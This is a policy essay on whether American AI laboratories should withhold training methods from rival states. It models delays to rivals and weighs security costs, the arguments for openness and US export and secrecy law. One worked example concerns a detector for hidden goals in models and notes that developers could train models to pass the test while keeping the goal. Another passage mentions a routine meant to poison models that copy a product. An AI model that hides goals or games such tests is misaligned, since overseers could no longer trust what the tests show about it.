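New hires don't show that anyone has closed a channel, and recent incidents suggest that the laboratories still need much better security. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24, summarizing a November 2026 article in Vox, describes a recording device that went unnoticed in an OpenAI meeting room for days. OpenAI had no sign that the suspected employee had improperly obtained model weights or source code. Separately, people from a start-up got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in under 12 hours. This is a secondhand account, and there is no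 public evidence that a rival state learned anything from either incident. But if a start-up can get in that quickly, a leak rate of 4 a year is plausible for a determined state.

### Where the model breaks down

Treating the rates of leaking and rediscovery as constant is a simplification. A secret that hundreds of engineers come to use will leak faster in its second year than in its first, and a rival becomes more likely to rediscover an idea as the rest of the field moves towards it. The true delay would therefore be shorter than the early rates suggest.

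The model also ignores shelf life. Suppose something better replaces the method at a rate of *s* per year. Withholding then stops mattering when the rival gets the method or when the method becomes obsolete, whichever comes first, and the formula becomes

usable months = 12 × *a* / (*r* + *l* + *s*)

If a method lasts a year on average, *s* is 1. The benefit of withholding falls to 1.9 months for the ill-informed rival, 5.4 for the well-informed one and 1.8 for the well-informed one with access. In a fast-moving field, it is therefore much more worthwhile to withhold results from a well-informed rival without access than from an ill-informed one. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from prior knowledge. The ill-informed rival would have taken four years to find the method, but the method would have been obsolete for most of that time.

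Nobody knows *r* for any real method. Wiener's three projects suggest an *r* of about 1 or 2 for strong teams working on the same problem. DeepSeek previewed R1 ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, which would put *r* at about 5, but DeepSeek had a head start and a public hint. Soviet physicists tested a bomb of their own design six years after the Americans tested theirs, even with stolen material to learn from. These examples make rediscovery look faster than it is, because we don't hear about the secrets that rivals never found.

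An analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the possible delays rather than the possible rates. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75. The corresponding delays are 48 months and about 7 months, which average about 27 months, whereas the average rate of 1 gives a delay of only 12 months. Uncertainty about a rival's abilities therefore makes withholding look more valuable, at least for methods that stay useful for a long time.

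There is also more than one rival. If five Chinese companies each had an *r* of 1 and worked independently, the first to find the method would take 2.4 months on average. The early discovery matters little if that company keeps it secret, but DeepSeek usually publishes, and then all five have the method. The companies read the same papers and hire from one another, so they are not independent, and the true average would be between 2.4 and 12 months.

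Even if China had every American result, Russia, Iran and North Korea might not, which is a reason to withhold future research. Aschenbrenner worried about those countries as well, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable actors, who are the hardest to influence. There is almost no public evidence on what the three countries know about AI laboratories' methods, so any numerical estimate would be rash.

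Finally, another American laboratory might discover the same thing and publish it, so a laboratory that withholds a finding on its own may not keep it from rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They have a point, because if every laboratory publishes on the grounds that others might, nothing is withheld. But a laboratory with no influence over its competitors still has to expect that some of them will publish.

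### If compute is the real constraint

Dotterrer argues that ideas spread anyway, so what matters is who has the chips. If he is right, a government that wants to hold back a rival should control hardware rather than research.

Methods still matter to Chinese laboratories, even though chips limit what they can do. A method that halves the compute needed for a result effectively doubles a laboratory's compute, whether it has a little or a lot. Aschenbrenner thought it inconsistent that the United States went to great lengths to impose export controls that raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold, while letting methods that offered a threefold saving leak. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Chinese developers have responded to the controls with more efficient models and better software. They have good reason to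 want an American method that saves compute.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much withholding could achieve. Suppose American laboratories withheld everything, all progress came from their secrets, and each secret reached the rival after an average of 12 months. The rival's methods would then be a year behind, and if efficiency triples each year, it would need three times as much compute for the same result. With standing access, the delay would be 2.4 months and the rival would need only about 1.25 times as much. A factor of 10, Aschenbrenner's lower figure, would require an average delay of about two years, or one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually, as Anson Ho now thinks most likely. Aschenbrenner's upper figure of 100 looks unattainable. These estimates are generous, because some progress comes from published work and from the rival's own research.

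A shortage of chips might also slow a rival's discoveries, which would make withholding more effective. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Many needed little compute. The inventors of the transformer, for example, trained each of their models on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no calculation to test, though some of those needed a lot of hardware for a short time. If a regulator had limited every researcher to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

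That supports the argument from prior knowledge, since it suggests that *r* stays high even when chips are scarce. But Barnett cautions that published papers leave out failed experiments, and that the first paper on a method rarely includes the large runs that prove it works at scale. His list also covers only disclosed methods used before post-training. Methods that closed laboratories keep secret may have taken much more compute to find. The compute used for the more compute-intensive innovations on his list has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and he expects the typical one to need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, which the leading Chinese laboratories could afford but most others could not.

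Finding a result can take far more compute than using it. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla result on model size, but anyone who knows the result can apply it without repeating that work. A rival short of chips has a low *r* and a high *a* for results like this, so it loses a lot if the laboratory withholds them.

A chip shortage can make withholding more effective even if it makes a result harder to use as well as harder to find. If a shortage cuts the well-informed rival's *r* from 1 to 0.5 and its *a* from 0.9 to 0.6, the benefit of withholding rises from 10.8 usable months to 14.4.

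### Knowing that it can be done

The model also assumes that the secret's existence doesn't make the rival search harder. That is reasonable if the rival has never heard of the result, but often the laboratory has announced it or is selling a product that depends on it.

Wiener thought the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible, and that the United States had given it away by using one. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Taken literally, this halves the remaining wait, so the well-informed rival's *r* doubles from 1 to 2, and withholding denies it 5.4 usable months instead of 10.8.

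His estimate is a guess, but o1-preview is an example of what he meant. OpenAI's announcement alone gave DeepSeek a hint about where extra compute would improve results. Cohen and Levinthal would have expected a well-informed rival to benefit most from such a hint, because expertise helps a company judge which early signs of progress to take seriously.

Wiener overstated his case when he added that scientists almost anywhere could build the bomb within a few years of learning it was possible. Many countries lacked the materials or never tried, but technical details were also an obstacle. Aschenbrenner's favourite example is graphite. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Early in 1941, Walther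 Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg, got an incorrect measurement and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project had no American figure to check this against, and went on to use heavy water, which was scarce.

Aschenbrenner overstates the case when he says this doomed the German bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon showed that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but the army judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. By 1942 it had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, for reasons that went well beyond graphite. Still, the German physicists knew as well as anyone that fission released energy and neutrons, and seeing a single unpublished number could have kept them from making a mistake about graphite.

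How much of a secret a hint gives away depends on why the rival doesn't have the method yet. If the rival has the tools but doubts that the idea is worth the money, an announcement removes the doubt. If it is already trying and keeps failing, as the ByteDance team did with GRPO's settings, it can learn that someone else has succeeded and still not know which setting to change.

A rival gets no such hint about a training trick that can't be detected from the product. From outside, the improvement looks like the result of more compute or better data, so the rival doesn't know there is a trick to look for. A company can therefore keep that kind of secret while selling the model.

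## What withholding costs

A laboratory that keeps a training technique from rival states also keeps it from American universities, smaller companies and allied governments that could use it, and people judging whether the product is safe can't examine the technique. These losses are harder to measure than the months of delay to a rival, and some would occur anyway, because companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons.

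### Slower research at home

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the economic case for sharing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He points out that algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one team can use an algorithm without leaving any less of it for others. Publishing lets everyone benefit at almost no extra cost and saves other teams from repeating the work, which Wiener's three wartime projects had to do. If five American laboratories had each needed to train 400 models, as Google DeepMind did, to find the Chinchilla result independently, they would have trained 2,000 models in total.

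Universities and small companies probably lose the most from withholding. They train small models, and Mertens and colleagues found that know-how makes the most difference between developers at that size. They can turn to Chinese work instead, and many already do, since Chinese models dominate among the open-weight models used in research papers. Allies presumably face the same choice, although there is little public evidence about them.

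Even partial withholding slows people down. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of 15 that came with data alone. The sample is tiny, and researchers who share code may be more careful to begin with. Still, the result is consistent with the two months that the ByteDance team spent on GRPO's missing settings.

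Economists have long replied that companies pay for research because they can profit from the results, so a company that had to give them all away might do less research. Bostrom lists reasons why it would still do some: research helps a company keep up with its field, copying takes time, and a discovery can raise the value of other things the company sells. He concludes that a single developer's decision to share more would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of a rule forcing everyone to share is unclear. The economists' argument is a good reason to let companies keep commercial secrets, but it doesn't support a rule that stops people from publishing work they want to publish.

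### What security costs inside a laboratory

A laboratory can keep a result out of a journal at little cost, but protecting it from an intelligence service is very expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for algorithmic insights. Each level is meant to stop attackers at the corresponding level of RAND's attacker scale and includes the measures of the levels below it.

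| Level | Examples of added measures | Burden on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intrusions on key computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Encrypted disks; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords; monitoring for unusual employee behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
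| 4 | Isolated networks; remote work only from approved locations; review of publications and social media; reporting of relationships | Reshapes the organization |
| 5 | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; travel restrictions; living quarters on site; nobody working across the top compartments | Reshapes the organization, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

RAND thinks many developers may already meet the first two security levels, and it compares the third to what defence contractors do. But China's intelligence services operate at level 4 or above, so a laboratory that wants to keep its results from them can't rely on the cheap measures.

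Compartments are a particular problem for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. An engineer whose training run has become unstable may need to know about the data, the optimizer and the chip software at once. Level 4 also includes planting false information to trace leaks, which is awkward when researchers build on one another's results.

RAND does not estimate how much all this would slow research, but a small slowdown adds up. Suppose compartments cut a laboratory's rate of progress by 20 per cent while a rival's own research continues at its old pace. The laboratory loses 2.4 months of progress each year, so a 12-month lead in methods is gone after five years. With a 5 per cent cut, the lead lasts 20 years. If the rival depends heavily on copying the laboratory, its progress slows too and the lead lasts longer.

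The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential.

Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young people. The leading American companies have hired well while publishing little, so high pay seems to make up for it. Universities can't offer such salaries. Rules on travel and relationships would burden staff with family abroad the most, and if these rules drove some of them to leave for China, they would take the laboratory's knowledge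 with them.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outside researchers find flaws that developers miss, but they need access to do it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings.

Bostrom gives a reason why outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. A developer soon notices when a model is weak, because it fails at its tasks, but can keep believing that an unsafe model is safe. People outside the company are less likely to share its optimism.

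*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned a skill or has simply seen the questions before.

A laboratory could fill many of these gaps without giving away its methods. Toner gave the senators a list of information worth disclosing:

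- results of tests of a model's capabilities and risks;
- the goals or specifications that a developer trains its models to follow;
- the developer's reasons for believing that its safeguards are sufficient, sometimes called a safety case;
- how much the company uses AI internally, and how far it has automated its own research;
- whistleblowers' reports of risks to the public.

She says this list overlaps very little with trade secrets such as model designs, training recipes and datasets. A company could give the more sensitive items to the government or an independent auditor instead of publishing them. She also points out that spies might already be able to reach this information inside companies, so the risk of disclosing it should be compared with that existing risk, not with perfect secrecy.

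Her distinction mostly holds, but a safety case can depend on training methods. A developer who claims that a model's written reasoning shows how it reaches its answers may have to explain how training affected that reasoning. News that a company has automated part of its research could also give rivals the kind of hint DeepSeek got from o1-preview. Toner would let developers remove sensitive details, which partly addresses these problems.

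Inspectors add more risk of a leak when fewer people in the laboratory already know the secret. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, adding ten inspectors to 200 employees raises the chance of a leak from about 63 to 65 per cent. Adding ten to a group of 20 raises it from about 10 to 14 per cent.

### The argument against obscurity

Computer security specialists distrust any system that is safe only because nobody knows how it works. Hall and colleagues trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume the enemy knows the system.

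Secrecy creates a false sense of security. It also leaves more of a system's flaws undiscovered, because fewer people can look for them. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which every entrant must publish its design for others to attack.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-defended system may make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main defence. They also do not want developers to publish every detail immediately. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer first and the public only after there has been time to fix it. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the faults quickly.

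For AI, this is a strong argument against hiding how safeguards work. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack only because nobody has yet found the right wording, secrecy only postpones the failure. The argument is much weaker for training methods. A rival who learns how a sound encryption method works gains nothing, but one who learns a better training method can build better models, however secure the original laboratory's systems are. Kerckhoffs's advice still applies to planning, because a government should be prepared for a rival to get the method.

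### Openness and a closer race

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would tighten the race to build very advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader who discovers a danger then can't stop to fix it without being overtaken. His example is a control method that takes six months to add after the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a developer also risks falling behind if it adopts a safeguard that slows its system down.

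Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead. Withholding could extend it. If every American method stayed secret for a year, the resulting threefold handicap in compute would equal about five months of lead. The true gain would be smaller, because American laboratories already withhold much of their research and the seven months include that effect. A longer lead over China doesn't protect a cautious laboratory from its American competitors, and the laboratory may use the extra time to move further ahead instead of making its systems safer.

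Bostrom does not reach a single verdict on openness, because the effects depend on what a developer shares:

| What is shared | Main argument for | Main argument against | His view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Faster progress and less risk of monopoly | A closer race | Beneficial in the near term, possibly harmful later |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can improve them | May reveal other technical details | Good |
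| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust between competitors | Little | Generally good |

Secrecy risks giving one company a monopoly on a critical algorithmic discovery. Bostrom thinks one company is more likely to make such a discovery alone than to control most of the world's computing power. If it keeps the discovery secret, a small group could gain a great deal of power over everyone else, including the government that wanted the secret kept.

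He also considers being open now and closing later, since early results will have spread by the time they matter most. The leading American labs have in effect done this since he wrote. The drawback is that nobody can trust a developer's promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer is free to stop sharing.

### Alarm and miscalculation

A rival may also notice that researchers in a field have stopped publishing. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, a result of the same secrecy that kept Fermi's graphite measurement from the Germans. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the Allied work, so the missing papers were not the only evidence Stalin had.

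Secrecy can also lead a government to overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged this belief. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States had already expanded its own missile programme. Similarly, American or Chinese officials might cut safety tests short if they wrongly believed that the other country's secret AI project was ahead.

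A laboratory can reduce this danger by revealing what its models can do without revealing how it made them. Bostrom says openness about capabilities and plans is enough to help others prepare, and Toner's test results would serve that purpose. But the rival has to believe the results, which is difficult when companies choose their own tests. Learning that the laboratory has a large lead might also make the rival try harder. The public evidence doesn't show whether silence or disclosure would alarm Beijing more.

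### How open AI research is now

The best-known measure of companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team based at Stanford. Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. Most companies submitted reports, and the team gathered the information itself for the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. OpenAI lost 14 points and the French company Mistral lost 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

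The fall in the average score exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team set a higher standard for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

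The index is also a poor guide to whether a company shares its algorithms. DeepSeek publishes detailed technical reports, but it belongs to a group with Meta and Alibaba that averages only 30, because most of the indicators concern other things. A company can reveal a lot about its methods while saying little about its data, users or risks. It could also say a lot about those while revealing little about its methods, as Toner wants.

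Published research has meanwhile become more open. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for features such as available code, and tested the method against human readings. The share of experimental papers that offered both code and data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. The study covers only published papers, so it can't show what companies withheld.

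*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers funded by industry had fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with them had increased. A rule that stopped the remaining company papers would therefore harm the field more than you would expect from their number.

### What commercial secrecy leaves for a security rule to add

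Much of the harm from withholding research already occurs because companies keep methods secret for commercial reasons. If OpenAI would keep a method secret to stay ahead of Google, universities lose access to it with or without a national security rule. For the leading closed labs, this fairly answers most complaints about lost publications. But in these cases the rule also wouldn't keep anything from China, because OpenAI wasn't going to publish the method anyway.

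A rule makes a difference only if it changes what people do. It might force a laboratory to guard its secrets better, which would impose the burdens of level 4. Commercial rivalry alone would rarely justify those burdens, because an ordinary competitor can't mount the kind of operation an intelligence agency can. A rule might also restrict the movement of staff between American companies, which now spreads unpublished methods. And it could keep results secret for longer than a company would. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for six months, but a classified result stays secret until an official decides to release it.

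Universities would lose much more from a withholding rule. They have few commercial reasons to keep results secret, and academic careers depend on publication, so they would otherwise have published nearly everything the rule stopped. The Corson panel found that very little Soviet technology came from universities, which suggests the benefit would be small, although academic AI research is closer to practical use than much of the science the panel considered.

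A strict ban on disclosing methods could also stop American developers from releasing open-weight models, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Researchers who want to run and modify a model on their own machines would then depend even more on Qwen and other Chinese models.

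## Deciding which results to withhold, and how

A laboratory or government has to decide case by case which results to withhold. Withholding a result may delay a rival by most of a year, or it may delay the rival by only a few weeks and set American universities back a good deal more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list factors to weigh, including the harm an insight could enable and the chance that others will find it independently, but they take no position on which insights deserve protection.

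### Six questions

The order matters, because a clear answer early on can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the rival already have it? Its technical reports and released code are the place to look, along with any recent hires who worked on the method. If it clearly does, there is nothing left to keep from it.
2. Could it use the result? A state without large computing clusters gains little from a method that only pays off in very large training runs.
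3. How soon would it find the result without help? A rival that has published experiments in the same direction is probably close.
4. Can the laboratory keep the result? This depends on how many people know it, whether the product gives it away, and whether another company is about to publish the same thing.
5. What does the home side lose? Only losses that the restriction itself causes should count, not those from ordinary commercial secrecy.
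6. How long should the restriction last? It should end once the rival has probably found the method or the method is probably out of date.

The delay model can combine the answers about the rival and the secret, with one addition, *h*, the chance that the rival already has the result:

usable months denied = 12 × (1 − *h*) × *a* / (*r* + *l* + *s*)

As before, *a* is the chance that the rival could use the result, and *r*, *l* and *s* are the yearly rates at which the rival rediscovers the method, the method leaks to the rival, and the method becomes obsolete. The formula leaves out the losses that withholding causes at home, which can justify publishing even a result that would stay secret for a long time.

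### Three invented results

Suppose an American laboratory, whose rival is a strong Chinese laboratory, has three new results. The first is a training method, known to 200 staff, that cuts compute by a third. The second is a new kind of model whose behaviour will reveal its central idea as soon as it goes on sale. The third is a technique for detecting hidden goals, which a model pursues but does not show in ordinary use.

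| | Training method | New kind of model, once launched | Hidden-goal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival has it already (*h*) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance it could use it (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rediscovery per year (*r*) | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Leaks to the rival per year (*l*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Obsolescence per year (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Usable months denied | 4.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
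| Decision | Withhold | Launch, but hold back the recipe briefly | Publish |

Saving a third of the compute makes training 1.5 times as efficient. That equals about four months of average progress if efficiency triples each year, or two months if it rises tenfold. If each of 200 staff has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the method in a year, there would be about one leak a year. In the table, a quarter of leaks are assumed to reach the rival. Without the method, the rival needs 50 per cent more compute for the same result, and withholding prolongs that disadvantage by about five months.

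The company would have kept such a method from its American competitors anyway, so the US loses little by withholding it. But stricter secrecy would hardly be worthwhile. Cutting the group with access from 200 people to 20 would add only about three weeks to the rival's delay, because the delay depends more on rediscovery and obsolescence than on leaks, and 180 engineers would lose a tool they use.

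A Chinese technical report describing the method would reverse the decision to withhold it, since the laboratory would then be keeping it only from people in its own country. A spy on the training team would also remove most of the benefit of withholding, reducing it to about 1.6 months, but the laboratory should then look for the spy before it considers publishing.

For the new kind of model, the main choice is when to launch. As with o1-preview, keeping the idea secret achieves little once customers can see what the product does. The laboratory could postpone the launch by six months, during which the rival would have no hint and its *r* would stay at 1. That would raise the months denied from 2.0 to 4.1. But the laboratory would give up half a year of sales to deny its rival two more months, and an American competitor might launch first.

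Keeping a model off the market also gives spies a reason to target it. Lohn pointed out in April 2026 that nobody in China could try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

It makes more sense to launch the product and withhold the recipe for a few months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer can protect its weights at a higher security level than its insights, an approach that would suit a model whose central idea is already public. The decision would change if seeing the product did not help the rival much, perhaps because the recipe depended on settings that took hundreds of failed runs to find. If *r* stayed at 1 after the launch, withholding the recipe would deny the rival 5.6 months, and the laboratory should guard it as carefully as the training method.

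The detector is the result the laboratory should publish, even though it has the highest figure in the table. A Chinese model with an undetected hidden goal could harm Americans too, so the United States gains if Chinese engineers use the detector. Publishing it would also let outside researchers look for flaws. Developers who know exactly how the test works might train models to pass it without removing the hidden goal, but the laboratory can reduce that risk by publishing the method and keeping the test questions private.

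The decision would be different if the detector also made models much more capable, for instance by giving developers a better training signal. The lab could then share it confidentially with auditors and other companies' safety teams while it worked out whether the safety use could be separated from the capability gain.

A laboratory can use the same rates to estimate when each restriction should end. If the rival did not have the result at the start, the chance that the secret is still useful and unknown to the rival falls to one in five after 1.6/(*r* + *l* + *s*) years. That is 11 months for the training method and four months for the recipe behind the new kind of model. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers lies between the two. A laboratory can't know these rates precisely, but it can set a review date and require someone to argue for any extension.

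### Seven ways to withhold a result

| Instrument | Who decides | What it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company | Whatever its staff want to publish | Managers protect profits more than national security; staff leave with the knowledge |
| Delay | The company, sometimes at a funder's request | A finished paper | Someone else publishes first |
| Publishing the finding without the recipe | The company | Settings, data and code | The announcement tells rivals where to look |
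| Disclosure only to government or auditors | The company, or lawmakers who require it | Test results, safety cases, sometimes methods | More people can leak it; the public can't check it |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Unpublished technology sent abroad or shared with foreign staff | Publishing removes the control |
| Patent secrecy order | The patent office, on a government agency's advice | Inventions in patent applications | The company never applies for a patent |
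| Classification | Authorized officials | Information the government owns, produces or controls | It doesn't reach purely private research, and officials are slow to lift it |

The company's own options are quick and easy to reverse, which suits secrets that last only months. But they work only if the company wants to use them. A company in financial trouble might publish a method to attract staff or customers, even if doing so helped China. Companies also reveal secrets by accident. In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked onto the internet. Lohn told the commission that Chinese readers would have noticed a routine in it that Anthropic used to poison models trained to copy its product.

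Disclosure to the government alone is already common for matters other than algorithms. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House gave leading laboratories a draft of its safety and security standards in July 2026 but had not made it public by the end of the month. The administration was also considering an independent regulator to vet models, patterned on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a regulator could examine a training method without publishing it.

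### What American law allows

A company can keep its research secret without anyone's permission. The US government has much less power over a company that wants to publish.

The main tool is the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. As Lawfare explains, they cover intangible technology as well as goods. If an American engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country.

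But the regulations exempt information that is already publicly available without limits on sharing it further, and, in line with NSDD-189, fundamental research that researchers ordinarily publish. Oddly, an engineer might therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method to one foreign colleague, but not to post it online for everyone. A university that accepts limits on publishing a project can lose the research exemption for it, and may then need licences before foreign students can take part.

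The control list has no entry specifically for AI training methods, so an unpublished method generally needs a licence only for certain destinations, recipients or uses. The government came closest to a broader rule in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted openly published weights and did not cover training methods. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

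The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government more power over private research. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who disobey can go to prison. The act is of little use for AI because a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret rarely has a good reason to describe it in a patent application.

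Classification mostly applies to the government's own information. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They could classify the results of a defence contract, but not a method that a company developed with its own money and staff.

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers private work, so a physicist who thought of a new bomb design at home would in theory have created restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define which algorithms count. Bomb designs have few civilian uses, whereas the same training method can improve both a medical chatbot and a hacking tool.

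### The Progressive case

In 1979, the US government tried to use the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the main principles from public documents, interviews with scientists and tours of weapons factories.

The government asked a federal court to block publication of Morland's article. Such an order, called a prior restraint, bans something before it is published, and American courts allow one only in extreme cases. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article was different. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it could help a medium-sized country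 build a hydrogen bomb faster by helping it avoid approaches that would fail. He granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The information did not stay secret. While the case was before an appeals court, researchers found that a government library had left reports with similar information on its open shelves. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had assembled much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

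Warren's reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI training method. His case involved a weapon that could destroy cities and a statute that expressly covered the information. The harm from a cheaper way to train models is far less direct, and no comparable statute exists. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court also held that the constitutional protection of free speech covers computer source code. The government would have a better chance of blocking a paper that explained how to use a model to make a weapon, but its argument would then be about the weapon rather than the training method.

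The case also shows that a ban can work badly when several people can find the secret. Morland and Hansen were amateurs working from public sources, so *r* was higher than officials thought. The lawsuit then raised *r* further by confirming that Morland was close to the truth.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can use export controls against an AI company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5.21 pm on 12 June the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

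The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the secret letter effectively withdrew a technology worldwide, and that nobody has settled whether a model's reply to a foreign user is an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

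The department had acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, Tech Policy Press reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

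The order concerned access to finished models, not research, but the department could presumably send a similar letter about an unpublished training method. The legal basis would be clearer, because the deemed-export rule covers explaining a method to a foreign engineer. A laboratory might then, absurdly, have to bar foreign staff from a method they had invented. Lutnick's later letter exempted foreign employees, which suggests that officials came to see this problem.

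The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. This is too strong for models that run on a company's own servers, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide in one evening. The argument is much stronger for algorithms, because an engineer who knows a two-sentence training trick can simply tell it to a friend at another company.

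### Proposals in Washington and Beijing

American lawmakers have concentrated on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. This would give the government more information about methods without necessarily making it public.

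Senators introduced another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April 2026. Lohn doubts it is strong enough to deter model theft, but thinks it could help make distilling American models clearly unlawful, which it may not be now. *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) reports that two senators introduced four bills in August on export controls, foreign espionage and tracking China's AI capabilities.

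Congress is also promoting openness. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. No prominent proposal in Washington would stop researchers from publishing algorithms. Given the Progressive case, such a law would probably face a long court fight.

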